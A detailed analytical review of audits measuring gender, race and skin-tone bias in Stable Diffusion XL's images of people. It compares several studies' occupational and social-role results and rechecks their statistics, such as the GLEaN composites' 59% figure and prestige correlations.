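A much smaller test points the same way. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025), all four SDXL pictures of "a thug" showed a Black face in the style of a police photograph. If the true share of Black faces were the same as in the default, four out of four would happen only about once in 80 attempts, so the result is some evidence of an association. But four pictures are too few to estimate its strength well, since even a true share of 47% would produce four out of four about one time in twenty.

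The same study found that two newer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, drew "a terrorist" with a mask, which hid the person's ethnicity. If SDXL also draws some terrorists with masks, large audits may have left those pictures out of their counts.

### "An attractive person"

Luo and colleagues give exact figures for "an attractive person", a prompt close to "beautiful". They ran it on SDXL and four other open-weight models and labelled the images with their fine-tuned classifier. "Young" means 30 or under.

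| Model | Women (%) | White (%) | Young (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 89.69 | 78.75 | 99.06 |
| SDXL | 69.38 | 94.69 | 100 |
| PixArt-Σ | 83.44 | 100 | 100 |
| Stable Cascade | 84.69 | 91.88 | 100 |
| Playground 2.5 | 65 | 97.5 | 100 |

The percentages are consistent with a sample of 320 images per model. At that size, chance could move SDXL's share of women by about 5 percentage points in either direction and its share of White people by about 2.5, which is too little to change the overall result.

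The share of women is 69%, nearly double the 35% that AlDahoul and colleagues measured for the default. The White shares are harder to compare, because the classifier used here has no Latinx or Middle Eastern category and must put those faces in other categories. But even if it had labelled all of them White, the default would be about 59% White, far below the 95% found here. Differences in prompts and settings between the two studies could explain some of the remaining 36-point gap, but probably not all of it.

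The age figure is much weaker evidence of an association, even though it is the most extreme in the row. AlDahoul and colleagues found that people aged 20 to 39 were the largest age group in nearly every occupation they tested, so SDXL may draw almost everyone young, whether or not the prompt says "attractive". To measure the effect of that word, an auditor would need the share of young people for "a person", measured with the same classifier.

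The people in SDXL's images of attractive people are less uniformly female but more uniformly White than those in Stable Diffusion 1.5's. A single bias score that averaged gender and race would hide these opposite changes.

### Forty roles as composite portraits

GLEaN is the widest survey of social roles in SDXL, covering 40 prompts such as "an immigrant", "a judge", "an orphan" and "a drug dealer". Ding and colleagues wanted to make bias visible to people with no statistical training, so they turned each prompt into one composite portrait. They also ran a study of 291 people, in which 150 saw the portraits and 141 saw a data table instead. They made each portrait in four steps.

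1. They generated a large batch of images per prompt, using SDXL 1.0 with its refiner, 50 sampling steps and a guidance scale of 8. The only negative prompt was "watermark, text".

2. They found the tip of the nose and the centres of both eyes in each picture, and rejected faces that were turned to the side or strongly tilted. For example, they dropped a picture if the distance from the nose to the nearer eye was less than 65% of the distance to the farther one.

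3. They rotated, enlarged and shifted the remaining pictures until the eyes were level, 120 pixels apart and in the same place on an 800 by 800 pixel canvas.

4. They took the median colour value at each pixel over all the aligned pictures.

SDXL mostly produced clip art for "a receptionist", so the researchers removed the images that did not look like photographs before making the composite.

The software labelled 34 of the 40 portraits as men. The six women were the nurse, the pharmacist, the receptionist, the social worker, the orphan and the "elite". Ding and colleagues point out that four of these are stereotypically female jobs. They also connect the orphan, the only woman among the marginalized roles, with benevolent sexism, the attitude that women are vulnerable and need men's protection.

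GLEaN concludes that men are SDXL's default, but none of its 40 prompts was "a person", so it did not measure a default in the sense used here. Its 34 male portraits are also no evidence that social roles push SDXL further towards men. If naming a role had no effect and 65% of the pictures for every prompt showed men, as in the default, each composite would probably look male, and the total would be about 40 out of 40. The six female portraits are more informative, because for those prompts the role probably moved the mix towards women.

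Ding and colleagues sorted the prompts into five groups and compared the portraits' skin tones on the Monk scale, where a higher number means darker skin. The averages below come from their published scores for individual portraits.

| Role group | Portraits | Range on the Monk scale | Average | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar | 17 | 5–7 | 5.9 | 4 |
| Blue-collar | 6 | 6–8 | 6.5 | 0 |
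| Benevolent | 5 | 5–8 | 6.6 | 1 |
| Marginalized | 6 | 7–9 | 7.8 | 1 |
| Criminal | 6 | 8–9 | 8.2 | 0 |

Even the lightest portrait for a criminal role is darker than the darkest one for a white-collar role. Statistical tests confirmed that portraits were darker for marginalized and criminal roles and lighter for white-collar roles. Wilson and colleagues, who measured individual SDXL images, also found darker skin for most of the 93 stigmatized identities they tested. GLEaN compares the portraits only with one another, so it can show an association but not whether SDXL exaggerates differences that exist in society.

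### Where the figure of 59% comes from

Ding and colleagues report that role group explains 59% of the variance in skin tone. They used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which replaces the scores with ranks and checks whether some groups rank higher than others. The test gives a number $H$, which a standard formula turns into a share of variance. With $n = 40$ portraits and $k = 5$ groups, their published scores give $H \approx 24.5$, and

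$$\eta^2 = \frac{H - k + 1}{n - k} = \frac{24.5 - 5 + 1}{40 - 5} \approx 0.59$$

The calculation has one data point per prompt, so it measures how well the role group predicts the skin tone of a composite. It ignores differences among the pictures for one prompt, because the median has already removed them. The data therefore do not show that the role group largely determines the skin tone of any given SDXL picture.

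Those two readings can differ widely. The variance of the 40 scores is about 1.3, and role group explains 59% of that, or roughly 0.7. If individual images for the same prompt had a standard deviation of two Monk steps, or a variance of 4, the total variance would be about 5.3, and role group would explain only around 14% of it. The true figure depends on how much skin tone varies within each prompt. Ding and colleagues measured individual images for a table they showed to some viewers, but the 59% is based on the composites.

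The figure also depends on the choice of prompts. The researchers picked roles they expected to reveal bias, so the 40 prompts are not a random sample of social roles. Several are near-synonyms, such as "a convict", "an inmate" and "a prisoner", which probably produce very similar pictures but count as three independent observations in the test. A list with more ordinary jobs and fewer words for people in prison would probably have given a different percentage for the same model.

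### What a median face hides

A median can stay the same as the mix of people changes, then shift suddenly. Suppose one pixel on the cheek has a lightness of 70 in pictures of light-skinned people and 35 in pictures of dark-skinned people. The median is 70 whether 90 or 60 of 100 pictures show light-skinned people, but it drops to 35 if only 45 do. The average would fall gradually, from 66.5 to 56 to about 51. Real skin tones are spread more evenly, which softens the jump, but two prompts with quite different mixes can still produce similar composite portraits. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that composites can erase such split distributions.

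Some of their portraits are hard to reconcile with counts of individual images. The composite security guard has a Monk value of 6, the same as the composite lawyer, but AlDahoul and colleagues found that 88% of SDXL's security guards are Black and 56% of its lawyers are White. The composite pharmacist is a woman, but only 29% of the pharmacists in the same data are women. The two teams used different prompts and settings, which may have changed who appeared. The lighting, the face filter or the median may also have distorted the portraits.

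No portrait scored lighter than 5, even for roles that SDXL usually draws as White, so the measured values are probably too dark overall, perhaps because of shadows and indoor lighting. The ranking of the portraits is more reliable than their exact positions on the scale.

### Skin tone and predicted anger

Ding and colleagues also used software to estimate how likely each portrait was to show happiness, sadness or anger. Darker portraits received higher anger scores (p < 0.001). They also tended to receive lower happiness scores, but that result (p = 0.027) did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. The prisoner scored 91% for anger, the felon 80% and the drug dealer 67%, while the nurse, the judge and the pastor all scored zero.

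The researchers see this as evidence that SDXL links darker skin with anger, but the roles offer a simpler explanation. SDXL may draw people in prison as both dark-skinned and angry without drawing dark-skinned people as angrier in general. As a rough check, the rank correlation between skin tone and anger in their published scores is about −0.1, or practically none, among the 28 portraits outside the criminal and marginalized groups. For example, the street vendor has darker skin than the lawyer (Monk values of 8 and 6) but scores 0.1% for anger, compared with the lawyer's 48%.

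The emotion software is another weak point, because Ding and colleagues applied it to blended faces and it may have its own biases. It rated the farmer as 100% sad. A better test would keep the role fixed and vary only the skin tone, for instance by prompting SDXL with "a Black lawyer" and "a White lawyer", and would also have people rate the expressions.

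## Gender across occupations

In 2025, AlDahoul and colleagues published in *Scientific Reports* the largest audit of SDXL's pictures of people at work. They generated 10,000 images for each of 32 occupations. Every prompt consisted of "a photo of a [occupation]" followed by "looking at the camera, closeup headshot facing forward, ultra quality, sharp focus". The negative prompt listed unwanted styles such as cartoons and paintings. The team used the SDXL 1.0 base model at 1024 by 1024 pixels, with 40 sampling steps and a guidance scale of 5.

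Their classifier labelled each face as female or male. These are the results for 14 of the 32 occupations:

| Occupation | Women (%) |
|---|---|
| Nurse | 99.3 |
| Secretary | 96.5 |
| Dietitian | 92.7 |
| Fashion model | 85.7 |
| Singer | 66.5 |
| TV presenter | 66.1 |
| Teacher | 35.2 |
| Pharmacist | 28.5 |
| Journalist | 26.0 |
| Cleaner | 10.1 |
| Lawyer | 7.0 |
| Doctor | 4.9 |
| Programmer | 0.6 |
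| Firefighter | 0.0 |

The first six rows show the only occupations on the full list with a female majority. Women make up less than 10% of the images in 20 occupations, and less than 1% in 11 of those. Only one of the 10,000 soldiers is a woman. Women's share is never between 36% and 66%, so no occupation is close to an even split.

Stable Diffusion XL can depict closely related jobs with very different shares of women. In its images, women make up 66.5% of singers but 1.2% of musicians, 30.6% of TikTokers but 3.8% of YouTubers, 35.2% of teachers but 2.5% of professors, and 92.7% of dietitians but 0.2% of chefs. An auditor who tested only one job from each field would therefore learn little about the other jobs in that field.

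AlDahoul and colleagues point out that SDXL depicts doctors and professors, two prestigious occupations, mostly as men. Prestige cannot fully explain this, because more than 99% of the janitors, garbage collectors and security guards it depicts are also men. The six occupations with a female majority involve either care and assistance or appearing in front of an audience, which fits familiar stereotypes. Musicians and YouTubers are exceptions to this pattern, because they also perform for an audience but do not have a female majority.

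### Three summaries of the imbalance

Three numbers make it easier to compare this list with other audits. The mean female share is the sum of the female shares divided by the number of occupations. The second number is a count of the occupations in which women are the majority. The third is the average distance from 50%, which ignores the direction of the imbalance. If $f_i$ is the percentage of women in occupation $i$ and there are $n$ occupations, it is

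$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |f_i - 50|$$

The table below gives all three for SDXL, calculated from AlDahoul and colleagues' 32 percentages, and for two hypothetical models with almost the same mean.

| Model | Mean female share (%) | Majority-female occupations | Average distance from 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 21.8 | 6 | 41.1 |
| Imaginary: 21.8% women in every occupation | 21.8 | 0 | 28.2 |
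| Imaginary: only women in 7 occupations, only men in 25 | 21.9 | 7 | 50.0 |

The mean shows that SDXL draws far more men than women, but it doesn't distinguish the three models, whereas the average distance from an even split does. SDXL's average distance of 41.1 points corresponds to a typical split of about 91 to 9, which is much more lopsided than a uniform shortage of women would produce. SDXL strongly tends to draw men and also sharply sorts occupations by gender. Nearly three quarters of the women in the 320,000 images appear in six occupations, and the median occupation has fewer than 5% women.

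The result is similar when the occupations are compared with SDXL's default. Women make up 35% of the images for "a photo of a person", and their share is 13 points lower in the average occupation. Naming an occupation shifts the share of women by 32 points on average, counting increases and decreases alike. Part of that shift may come from the headshot wording, which the default prompt did not include.

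The mean also depends heavily on which jobs the researchers chose. Their list has no receptionist, hair stylist or preschool teacher. Adding ten occupations with 95% women would raise the mean from 21.8% to 39.3%. The average distance from 50% would rise only from 41.1 to 42.0 points, so it is safer for comparing audits that use different lists.

### Two different answers for pharmacists

Ding and colleagues tested seven of the same occupations for GLEaN, their survey of composite portraits. They also used CLIP to label the gender of each image used in a portrait, and showed the resulting percentages to some participants in their user study. Their counts can therefore be compared directly with those of AlDahoul and colleagues.

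| Occupation | Women, AlDahoul and colleagues (%) | Women, Ding and colleagues (%) | Composite portrait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 99.3 | 94.6 | Woman |
| Pharmacist | 28.5 | 61.2 | Woman |
| Lawyer | 7.0 | 9.8 | Man |
| Doctor | 4.9 | 9.3 | Man |
| Professor | 2.5 | 16.7 | Man |
| Janitor | 0.2 | 2.8 | Man |
| Security guard | 0.1 | 7.0 | Man |

The two audits agree on the majority gender for every occupation except the pharmacist. In Ding and colleagues' images, most of the individual pharmacists are women, as is the median face, so the use of a median face does not explain the disagreement. The median face matches the majority gender of the images for 38 of their 40 prompts. The exceptions are the volunteer and the welfare recipient, whose median faces are male although 58% and 56% of the images show women. The median face seems to be a good guide to the majority unless the split is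 fairly even.

Chance cannot explain a gap of 33 points either, since Ding and colleagues generated more than 1,000 images per prompt. The remaining possible explanations are the labels, the selection of images, the settings and the wording of the prompt.

Labelling errors would have to be very large to explain why CLIP labelled 61.2% of the pharmacists as women and AlDahoul and colleagues' classifier labelled only 28.5% as women. If 28.5% were the true share, CLIP would have labelled almost half of the male pharmacists as women, yet it labelled only 9.3% of all the doctors as women. If 61.2% were the true share, AlDahoul and colleagues' classifier would have labelled more than half of the female pharmacists as men, yet it labelled 99.3% of the nurses as women.

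Selection is also unlikely to explain the difference. Ding and colleagues counted only images that passed their test for a level face looking at the camera. Pictures of women would have to pass about four times as often as pictures of men to raise the share of women from 28.5% to 61.2%.

The settings also differed. Ding and colleagues used stronger guidance, ten more steps, the refiner and a different negative prompt. In AlDahoul and colleagues' data, adding "pharmacist" to the prompt slightly lowers the share of women from the default of 35%, so stronger guidance should lower it further, not double it. The refiner acts only at the end, when the face already has its main features. The difference in negative prompts is harder to rule out as a cause, because nobody has tested how excluding paintings and cartoons affects the gender of SDXL's pharmacists.

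That leaves the wording of the prompts as the most likely cause. Ding and colleagues named only the role, as in "a pharmacist", while AlDahoul and colleagues asked for a sharp, high-quality headshot. None of the extra words refers to gender, but even a small addition can greatly change the share of men. *Beyond the Prompt* (Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues, 2025) reports that 82% of SDXL's paramedics were men when the prompt had no added adjective, but only 20% were men when it asked for a "beautiful" portrait.

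The pharmacist also stands out partly because a proportional change in the ratio of women to men shifts the percentage of women more when the ratio is near even. AlDahoul and colleagues' images show about 0.4 female pharmacists for every man, and Ding and colleagues' show about 1.6. This fourfold difference takes the share of women from 28.5% to 61%, which reverses the majority, whereas the same increase from 1% would reach only about 4%, a change few people would notice. For professors the ratio is almost eight times as high in Ding and colleagues' images, at 0.20 compared with 0.03, but women remain a small minority. Six of the seven occupations have more women in Ding and colleagues' count, so the cause is probably not specific to pharmacists.

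Running both prompts with the same settings and labelling all the images with the same classifier would test this explanation. Until someone does so, it is unsound to claim that SDXL generally draws pharmacists as either men or women.

### Medicine, science and teaching in other audits

Vandewiele and colleagues studied five hospital jobs in SDXL and five newer models. They asked for an ultra-realistic "portrait" of each worker, with either no adjective or "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral" before "portrait". They generated 100 images for each version of the prompt, or 500 per job and model, and labelled them by hand. They replaced the 68 of 15,000 images that showed both a man and a woman or nobody, and they found no androgynous faces.

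On average across the five versions, men made up 97% of SDXL's surgeons, 93% of its cardiologists, 82% of its hospital directors and 63% of its paramedics. All 500 nurses were women. These results are close to AlDahoul and colleagues' figures for doctors and nurses, even though the prompts differed and people labeled these images instead of a program. The association of nurses with women and doctors with men therefore does not depend on an automatic classifier.

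A small student-led study supports the same conclusion. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) generated 50 images for each of 30 prompts, some as short as "a doctor", and labelled them by hand. SDXL produced only men for doctors, chief executives and chief financial officers, and only women for nurses. Men made up 98% of the surgeons and 96% of the scientists. The figure for scientists fits AlDahoul and colleagues' results, in which women made up 4.3% of mathematicians, 1.5% of computer engineers and 0.2% of geologists.

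Hammad and Sowah also compared the prompts "a chef" and "a person cooking in the kitchen". In the Stable Diffusion models and Meta's Emu, the chefs were mostly men, while the people cooking were more often women. Both prompts describe much the same activity, so the job title seems to account for much of the difference.

The results for teachers are less clear. Hammad and Sowah found no significant departure from an even split for SDXL's teachers or hair stylists. Their published p-values (0.089 and 0.271) match a test on 100 images with splits of 59 to 41 and 56 to 44. They describe using 50 images, and the same proportions in a sample of that size would be even weaker evidence of an imbalance. A sample of 50 can easily be off by 14 percentage points, so their result for teachers does not seriously conflict with the 35.2% women that AlDahoul and colleagues found.

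Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested 20 occupations with five prompts each, such as "a headshot of a nurse" and "a person working as a nurse". They generated 100 SDXL images per occupation and labelled them with the program DeepFace. Their results, in the last column below, match the other audits for jobs that SDXL depicts as male, but not for nurses and social workers. All figures are percentages of women, and a dash means the table has no figure.

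| Occupation | AlDahoul and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Vandewiele and colleagues | Hammad and Sowah | Gupta and Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 99.3 | 94.6 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Social worker | – | 76.7 | – | – | 20 |
| Teacher | 35.2 | – | – | about half | 17–24 |
| Cleaner | 10.1 | – | – | – | 9 |
| Doctor | 4.9 | 9.3 | – | 0 | – |
| Surgeon | – | – | 3 | 2 | – |
| Construction worker | – | 6.2 | – | – | 3 |
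| Programmer | 0.6 | – | – | – | 3 |
| Firefighter | 0.0 | – | – | – | 2 |

Gupta and Brown report that 81.0% of their SDXL images show men, so the mean female share is 19.0%, close to the 21.8% in AlDahoul and colleagues' data. But their stereotype score, the average distance of each occupation's female share from 50%, is only 32.5 points, compared with 41.1 in AlDahoul and colleagues' data. With a mean of 19.0%, the score would be exactly 31.0 points if no occupation had a female majority. The actual score is only 1.5 points higher, so no occupation can have had more than about 65% women, although the list includes receptionists, babysitters and preschool teachers. By contrast, Ding and colleagues found 94% women among SDXL's receptionists.

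Both audits found that SDXL depicts workers mostly as men, but Gupta and Brown's data contain almost no strongly female occupations. Two choices in their method may explain this. They ran SDXL at 512 by 512 pixels, a quarter of the area it normally produces, which may have distorted faces or changed who appeared. They also switched off DeepFace's requirement to find a face before assigning a gender, so the program could label a picture even if it found no face, although Gupta and Brown state that every image had a detected face.

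One of them checked 50 randomly chosen images by eye and agreed with DeepFace on 48. This supports the overall male majority but is little evidence about nurses, because a random sample of 50 images spread over 20 occupations and four models would contain only two or three nurses, and probably no more than one from SDXL. For nurses, the two hand-labelled counts of 100% women are better evidence than DeepFace's 60%, especially as AlDahoul and colleagues' 10,000 images gave almost the same result as the hand counts. The evidence for social workers is weaker, since Ding and colleagues' 76.7% and Gupta and Brown's 20% both rest on automatic labels.

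## Race and skin tone across occupations

AlDahoul and colleagues also labelled the race of every face in their 320,000 pictures of people at work. The table lists all 32 occupations, from the largest White share to the smallest. The last column gives each job's social standing on a scale from 1 to 9, as rated by American adults in a survey reported in *Measuring Occupational Prestige on the 2012 General Social Survey* (Smith and Son, 2014). A dash means the survey had no matching job.

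| Occupation | White (%) | Black (%) | Middle Eastern (%) | Latinx (%) | Indian (%) | Asian (%) | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV presenter | 90.7 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| Dietitian | 87.5 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| Salesperson | 82.4 | 5.2 | 11.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| Accountant | 80.5 | 2.8 | 14.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Geologist | 80.4 | 5.5 | 12.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
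| Journalist | 80.1 | 3.3 | 14.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Pilot | 78.4 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Secretary | 77.6 | 9.4 | 2.3 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Pharmacist | 66.6 | 8.8 | 15.1 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 6.7 |
| Singer | 65.7 | 27.1 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | – |
| Manager | 65.2 | 13.4 | 10.2 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Nurse | 64.3 | 23.6 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| YouTuber | 62.8 | 13.7 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 2.6 | – |
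| Doctor | 62.3 | 6.1 | 22.6 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| Teacher | 61.6 | 18.3 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| Chef | 60.8 | 23.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| Fashion model | 57.9 | 37.3 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 5.3 |
| Mathematician | 56.8 | 10.8 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 12.8 | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| Lawyer | 56.4 | 20.7 | 12.0 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Professor | 51.9 | 10.3 | 15.5 | 8.4 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
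| Programmer | 50.5 | 15.7 | 18.1 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| TikToker | 41.5 | 31.4 | 5.4 | 11.0 | 4.3 | 6.4 | – |
| Firefighter | 40.5 | 50.0 | 7.7 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Janitor | 32.4 | 53.0 | 8.5 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Tailor | 31.5 | 31.5 | 26.2 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Soldier | 31.1 | 57.4 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| Musician | 28.3 | 52.4 | 12.2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 5.6 |
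| Computer engineer | 28.3 | 16.9 | 21.1 | 6.2 | 25.3 | 2.2 | 6.5 |
| Garbage collector | 28.3 | 18.3 | 37.7 | 5.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Cleaner | 14.1 | 53.5 | 8.2 | 10.7 | 10.5 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Security guard | 7.0 | 87.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Sushi chef | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 91.7 | – |

White people are the largest group in 24 of the 32 occupations and the majority in 21. Black people are the largest group in six: security guards, soldiers, cleaners, janitors, musicians and firefighters. Most sushi chefs are Asian, and the most common label for garbage collectors is Middle Eastern. The classifier often confuses Middle Eastern and Latinx faces, but the two groups combined are still overrepresented among garbage collectors, at 43% compared with about 12% of the images for "a person".

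### How far each job moves from the default

Black people make up 33% of SDXL's images for "a person", so a job with a 20% Black share has fewer Black people than this default, even though 20% is more than an equal share (16.7%). The Black share is above the default in only seven of the 32 jobs (the six in which Black people are the largest group, plus fashion models) and below it in the other 25.

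The prompt "a photo of a person" may produce unusually many Black faces, and it lacks the headshot wording of the job prompts. The average of the 32 jobs (54% White and 23% Black) can serve as a second baseline. The table shows how far each job is from both baselines, in percentage points.

| Occupation | White, from default | White, from average job | Black, from default | Black, from average job |
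|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesperson | +35 | +28 | −28 | −17 |
| Doctor | +15 | +8 | −27 | −17 |
| Lawyer | +9 | +2 | −12 | −2 |
| Professor | +5 | −2 | −23 | −12 |
| Garbage collector | −19 | −26 | −15 | −4 |
| Musician | −19 | −26 | +19 | +30 |
| Janitor | −15 | −22 | +20 | +30 |
| Security guard | −40 | −47 | +55 | +65 |

The associations for security guards, janitors and musicians are large whether measured against the default or the average job. The association between lawyers or professors and White people is small against the default and disappears or nearly disappears against the average job. SDXL's images of both occupations show mostly White people, but so do its images of most other occupations.

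### Does SDXL draw prestigious jobs as White and low-status jobs as Black?

AlDahoul and colleagues write that SDXL associates low-income jobs such as cleaner, janitor and security guard with Black people, and higher-prestige jobs such as doctor, lawyer and professor with White people. For all six jobs, the group they name is the largest one in the images. Six examples aren't enough to support the general claim, though, because it combines several assertions, some of which could be false even if the others are true.

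The table supports the claim that White people predominate in prestigious jobs. They are the majority in eight of the nine occupations with a standing of 6.2 or higher. The exception is the computer engineer, at 28% White and 25% Indian.

The claim also implies that White people are more common in those jobs than in less prestigious ones, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The nine highest-rated jobs are 61% White on average, the same as the twelve jobs rated from 5.2 to 6.1. Salespeople, rated only 3.9, are 82% White, and secretaries are 78% White.

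Whether SDXL draws workers in low-status jobs as Black depends almost entirely on the job. Americans gave salespeople, garbage collectors and security guards nearly the same status rating (3.9, 3.8 and 3.7), but SDXL draws 5%, 18% and 88% of them as Black. Black people make up a smaller share of its garbage collectors than of its lawyers.

Half or more of the depicted soldiers, musicians and firefighters are Black, and all three jobs score above the midpoint of the status scale. Soldiers, at 6.1, rank just behind mathematicians. These results count against the claim's implication that Black people are concentrated in low-status work.

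### A rank correlation with prestige

The whole table can be tested at once with Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. It ranges from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order), with 0 meaning no relation.

The prestige ratings come from face-to-face interviews in which 1,001 people each placed 90 cards with job titles on a ladder of nine boxes, according to the job's social standing (Hout, Smith and Marsden, 2015, *Prestige and Socioeconomic Scores for the 2010 Census Codes*). Most titles received about 83 ratings, so small differences between jobs mean little. The ratings reflected education and pay about equally. Once the researchers accounted for both, the share of Black workers in an occupation did not significantly predict its rating, so the scale is not simply a stand-in for an occupation's racial makeup.

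The survey has a reasonable match for 28 of SDXL's 32 occupations, such as "physician" for doctor, "fireman" for firefighter and "security guard in a bank" for security guard. The calculation ranks these 28 jobs by standing and again by White share, and takes the difference $d$ between each job's two ranks. Doctors rank 1st in standing and 12th in White share, so $d^2$ is 121. Salespeople rank 24th and 3rd, so theirs is 441. The squared differences for all 28 jobs add up to 2,811, and

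$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2811}{28 \times 783} \approx 0.23$$

For the Black share, the squared differences sum to 4,828, which gives a correlation of −0.32. Both correlations have the sign that the claim predicts, but they are weak. If two rankings of 28 jobs were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation above 0.375 or below −0.375 about one time in twenty.

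Some matches are debatable. The figures above are based on matching chefs to executive chefs, musicians to members of a symphony orchestra, teachers to grade school teachers and TV presenters to anchors. Matching them to head cooks, members of a rock band, high school teachers and TV announcers instead changes the correlations to 0.26 and −0.37, which are still weak.

Three jobs (security guard, janitor and cleaner) account for nearly all of the correlation with standing. Without them, it is −0.04 for the White share and −0.08 for the Black share. Janitor and cleaner are also nearly the same job, so they are hardly independent evidence.

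The claim looks stronger in group averages than in the correlation. The Black share averages 12% in the nine highest-rated jobs, 24% in the middle twelve and 37% in the lowest seven. No job in the top group is more than 24% Black, but the lowest group ranges from 5% to 88%, so its average describes few of the jobs in it. It fits the data better to say that SDXL strongly associates guarding and cleaning with Black people, and that it generates few images of Black people in the most prestigious jobs or as accountants, journalists and salespeople.

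### The near absence of Asian people

The classifier labelled about 14,000 of the 320,000 faces as Asian, and two thirds of those are sushi chefs. In the other 31 occupations, the Asian share averages 1.6%, about half the 3% in the default. The highest of these shares is 6.4%, for TikTokers. The classifier found no Asian faces among the 10,000 firefighters, or among the garbage collectors, geologists, janitors, journalists, salespeople or TV presenters.

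Labelling error is an unlikely explanation, because Asian faces were the easiest for this classifier to recognise. The choice of categories does matter for one job, computer engineer. Only 2.2% of the engineers are Asian, which in this audit means East or Southeast Asian, but another 25.3% are Indian. With a single category for all of Asia, the figure would be 27.5%, and SDXL might appear to over-represent Asian engineers.

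In SDXL's images, 2.3% of chefs and 91.7% of sushi chefs were Asian. This suggests that the model readily draws Asian people when a word in the prompt refers to an Asian culture, and rarely otherwise. One pair of jobs is weak evidence, and nobody has tested the pattern with more jobs, such as "a yoga teacher" or "a kung fu instructor".

*Bias in Generative AI* (2024) reports that Asian people made up more than half of Stable Diffusion's occupational portraits and Black people 5%, whereas the averages across SDXL's 32 jobs here are 4% Asian and 23% Black. Differences in the model version, the list of jobs, the prompts or the classifier could each contribute to the gap, so the results should not be pooled.

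### Race and gender together

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* cites research that Stable Diffusion over-represents White men in high-power and high-income professions. For SDXL, AlDahoul and colleagues published only separate totals for race and gender, so the share of images showing White men can only be given as a range, which is narrow when nearly everyone in a job has the same gender. White men make up 57% to 62% of the doctors, 60% to 65% of the managers and 49% to 52% of the professors, compared with at most 47% of the people in the default images. But they also make up at least 63% of the salespeople and at least 71% of the accountants, which is more than among doctors. Power and income therefore explain the share of White men no better than prestige explains the share of White people.

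Black women make up somewhere between 1.6% and 6.8% of all 320,000 images. There could be anywhere from 2.3 to 13 Black men for every Black woman. The ratio across all races is 3.6 men to one woman, so the published data are not enough to determine whether Black women are rarer than the general shortage of women would predict. Only the images of nurses, secretaries and fashion models are certain to include a substantial number of Black women. In the six occupations where Black people are the largest group, at most 10% of the images show women.

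When SDXL draws an occupation as female, it also tends to draw it as White. The six jobs with a female majority are 74% White on average, and the other 26 are 49% White. For the 28 jobs with a prestige rating, the rank correlation between the female share and the White share is 0.55, more than twice as strong as the one between prestige and the White share. This pattern was found in the data, not predicted beforehand, so it needs checking on a new list of jobs. Because these figures compare whole occupations, they do not show whether the women within a given job are more often White than the men. That would require the unpublished table of race by gender.

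Luo and colleagues found that SDXL and the other recent models in their benchmark come fairly close to gender balance but do much worse on racial diversity. AlDahoul and colleagues found a stronger gender imbalance: 78% of the people in their images of people at work are men. One reason for the difference may be that Luo and colleagues' prompts cover personal traits and social relations as well as occupations.

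### Security guards and janitors in two audits

The race labels and the skin tones in GLEaN, the survey of composite portraits, seem to contradict each other. GLEaN's composites of a security guard, a janitor, a lawyer and a judge are all a 6 on the Monk scale. Ding and colleagues also measured every image behind the portraits and published the average for each prompt. Seven of their prompts match an occupation in AlDahoul and colleagues' list.

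| Occupation | Black (%) | Composite portrait (Monk) | Average of individual images (Monk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security guard | 87.5 | 6 | 6.41 |
| Professor | 10.3 | 6 | 6.26 |
| Janitor | 53.0 | 6 | 6.25 |
| Nurse | 23.6 | 6 | 5.88 |
| Lawyer | 20.7 | 6 | 5.74 |
| Doctor | 6.1 | 5 | 5.28 |
| Pharmacist | 8.8 | 5 | 5.13 |

The two audits mostly agree on the order of the jobs, with a rank correlation of 0.75. The main exception is the professor, perhaps partly because a third of the professors are Indian, Middle Eastern or Latinx, groups that a count of Black faces leaves out. The audits disagree on the size of the gaps between jobs. The share of Black faces is 67 percentage points higher among security guards than among lawyers, but the guards' skin is only 0.67 of a step darker on the Monk scale.

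Taking a median over many pictures cannot be the main cause, because the averages of individual images show the same small gap. Rounding each composite to the nearest whole step hides some of the difference between the guard and the lawyer, but the full difference, visible in the averages, is still small.

The measurements may understate differences in skin tone. None of the 40 prompts has an average lighter than 5.13, so shadows may have darkened pale faces in the individual images, as they did in the composites, and brought their measurements closer to the others. SDXL itself may also be partly responsible, since Wilson and colleagues found that it produces a narrower and generally darker range of skin tones than versions 1.5 and 2.1.

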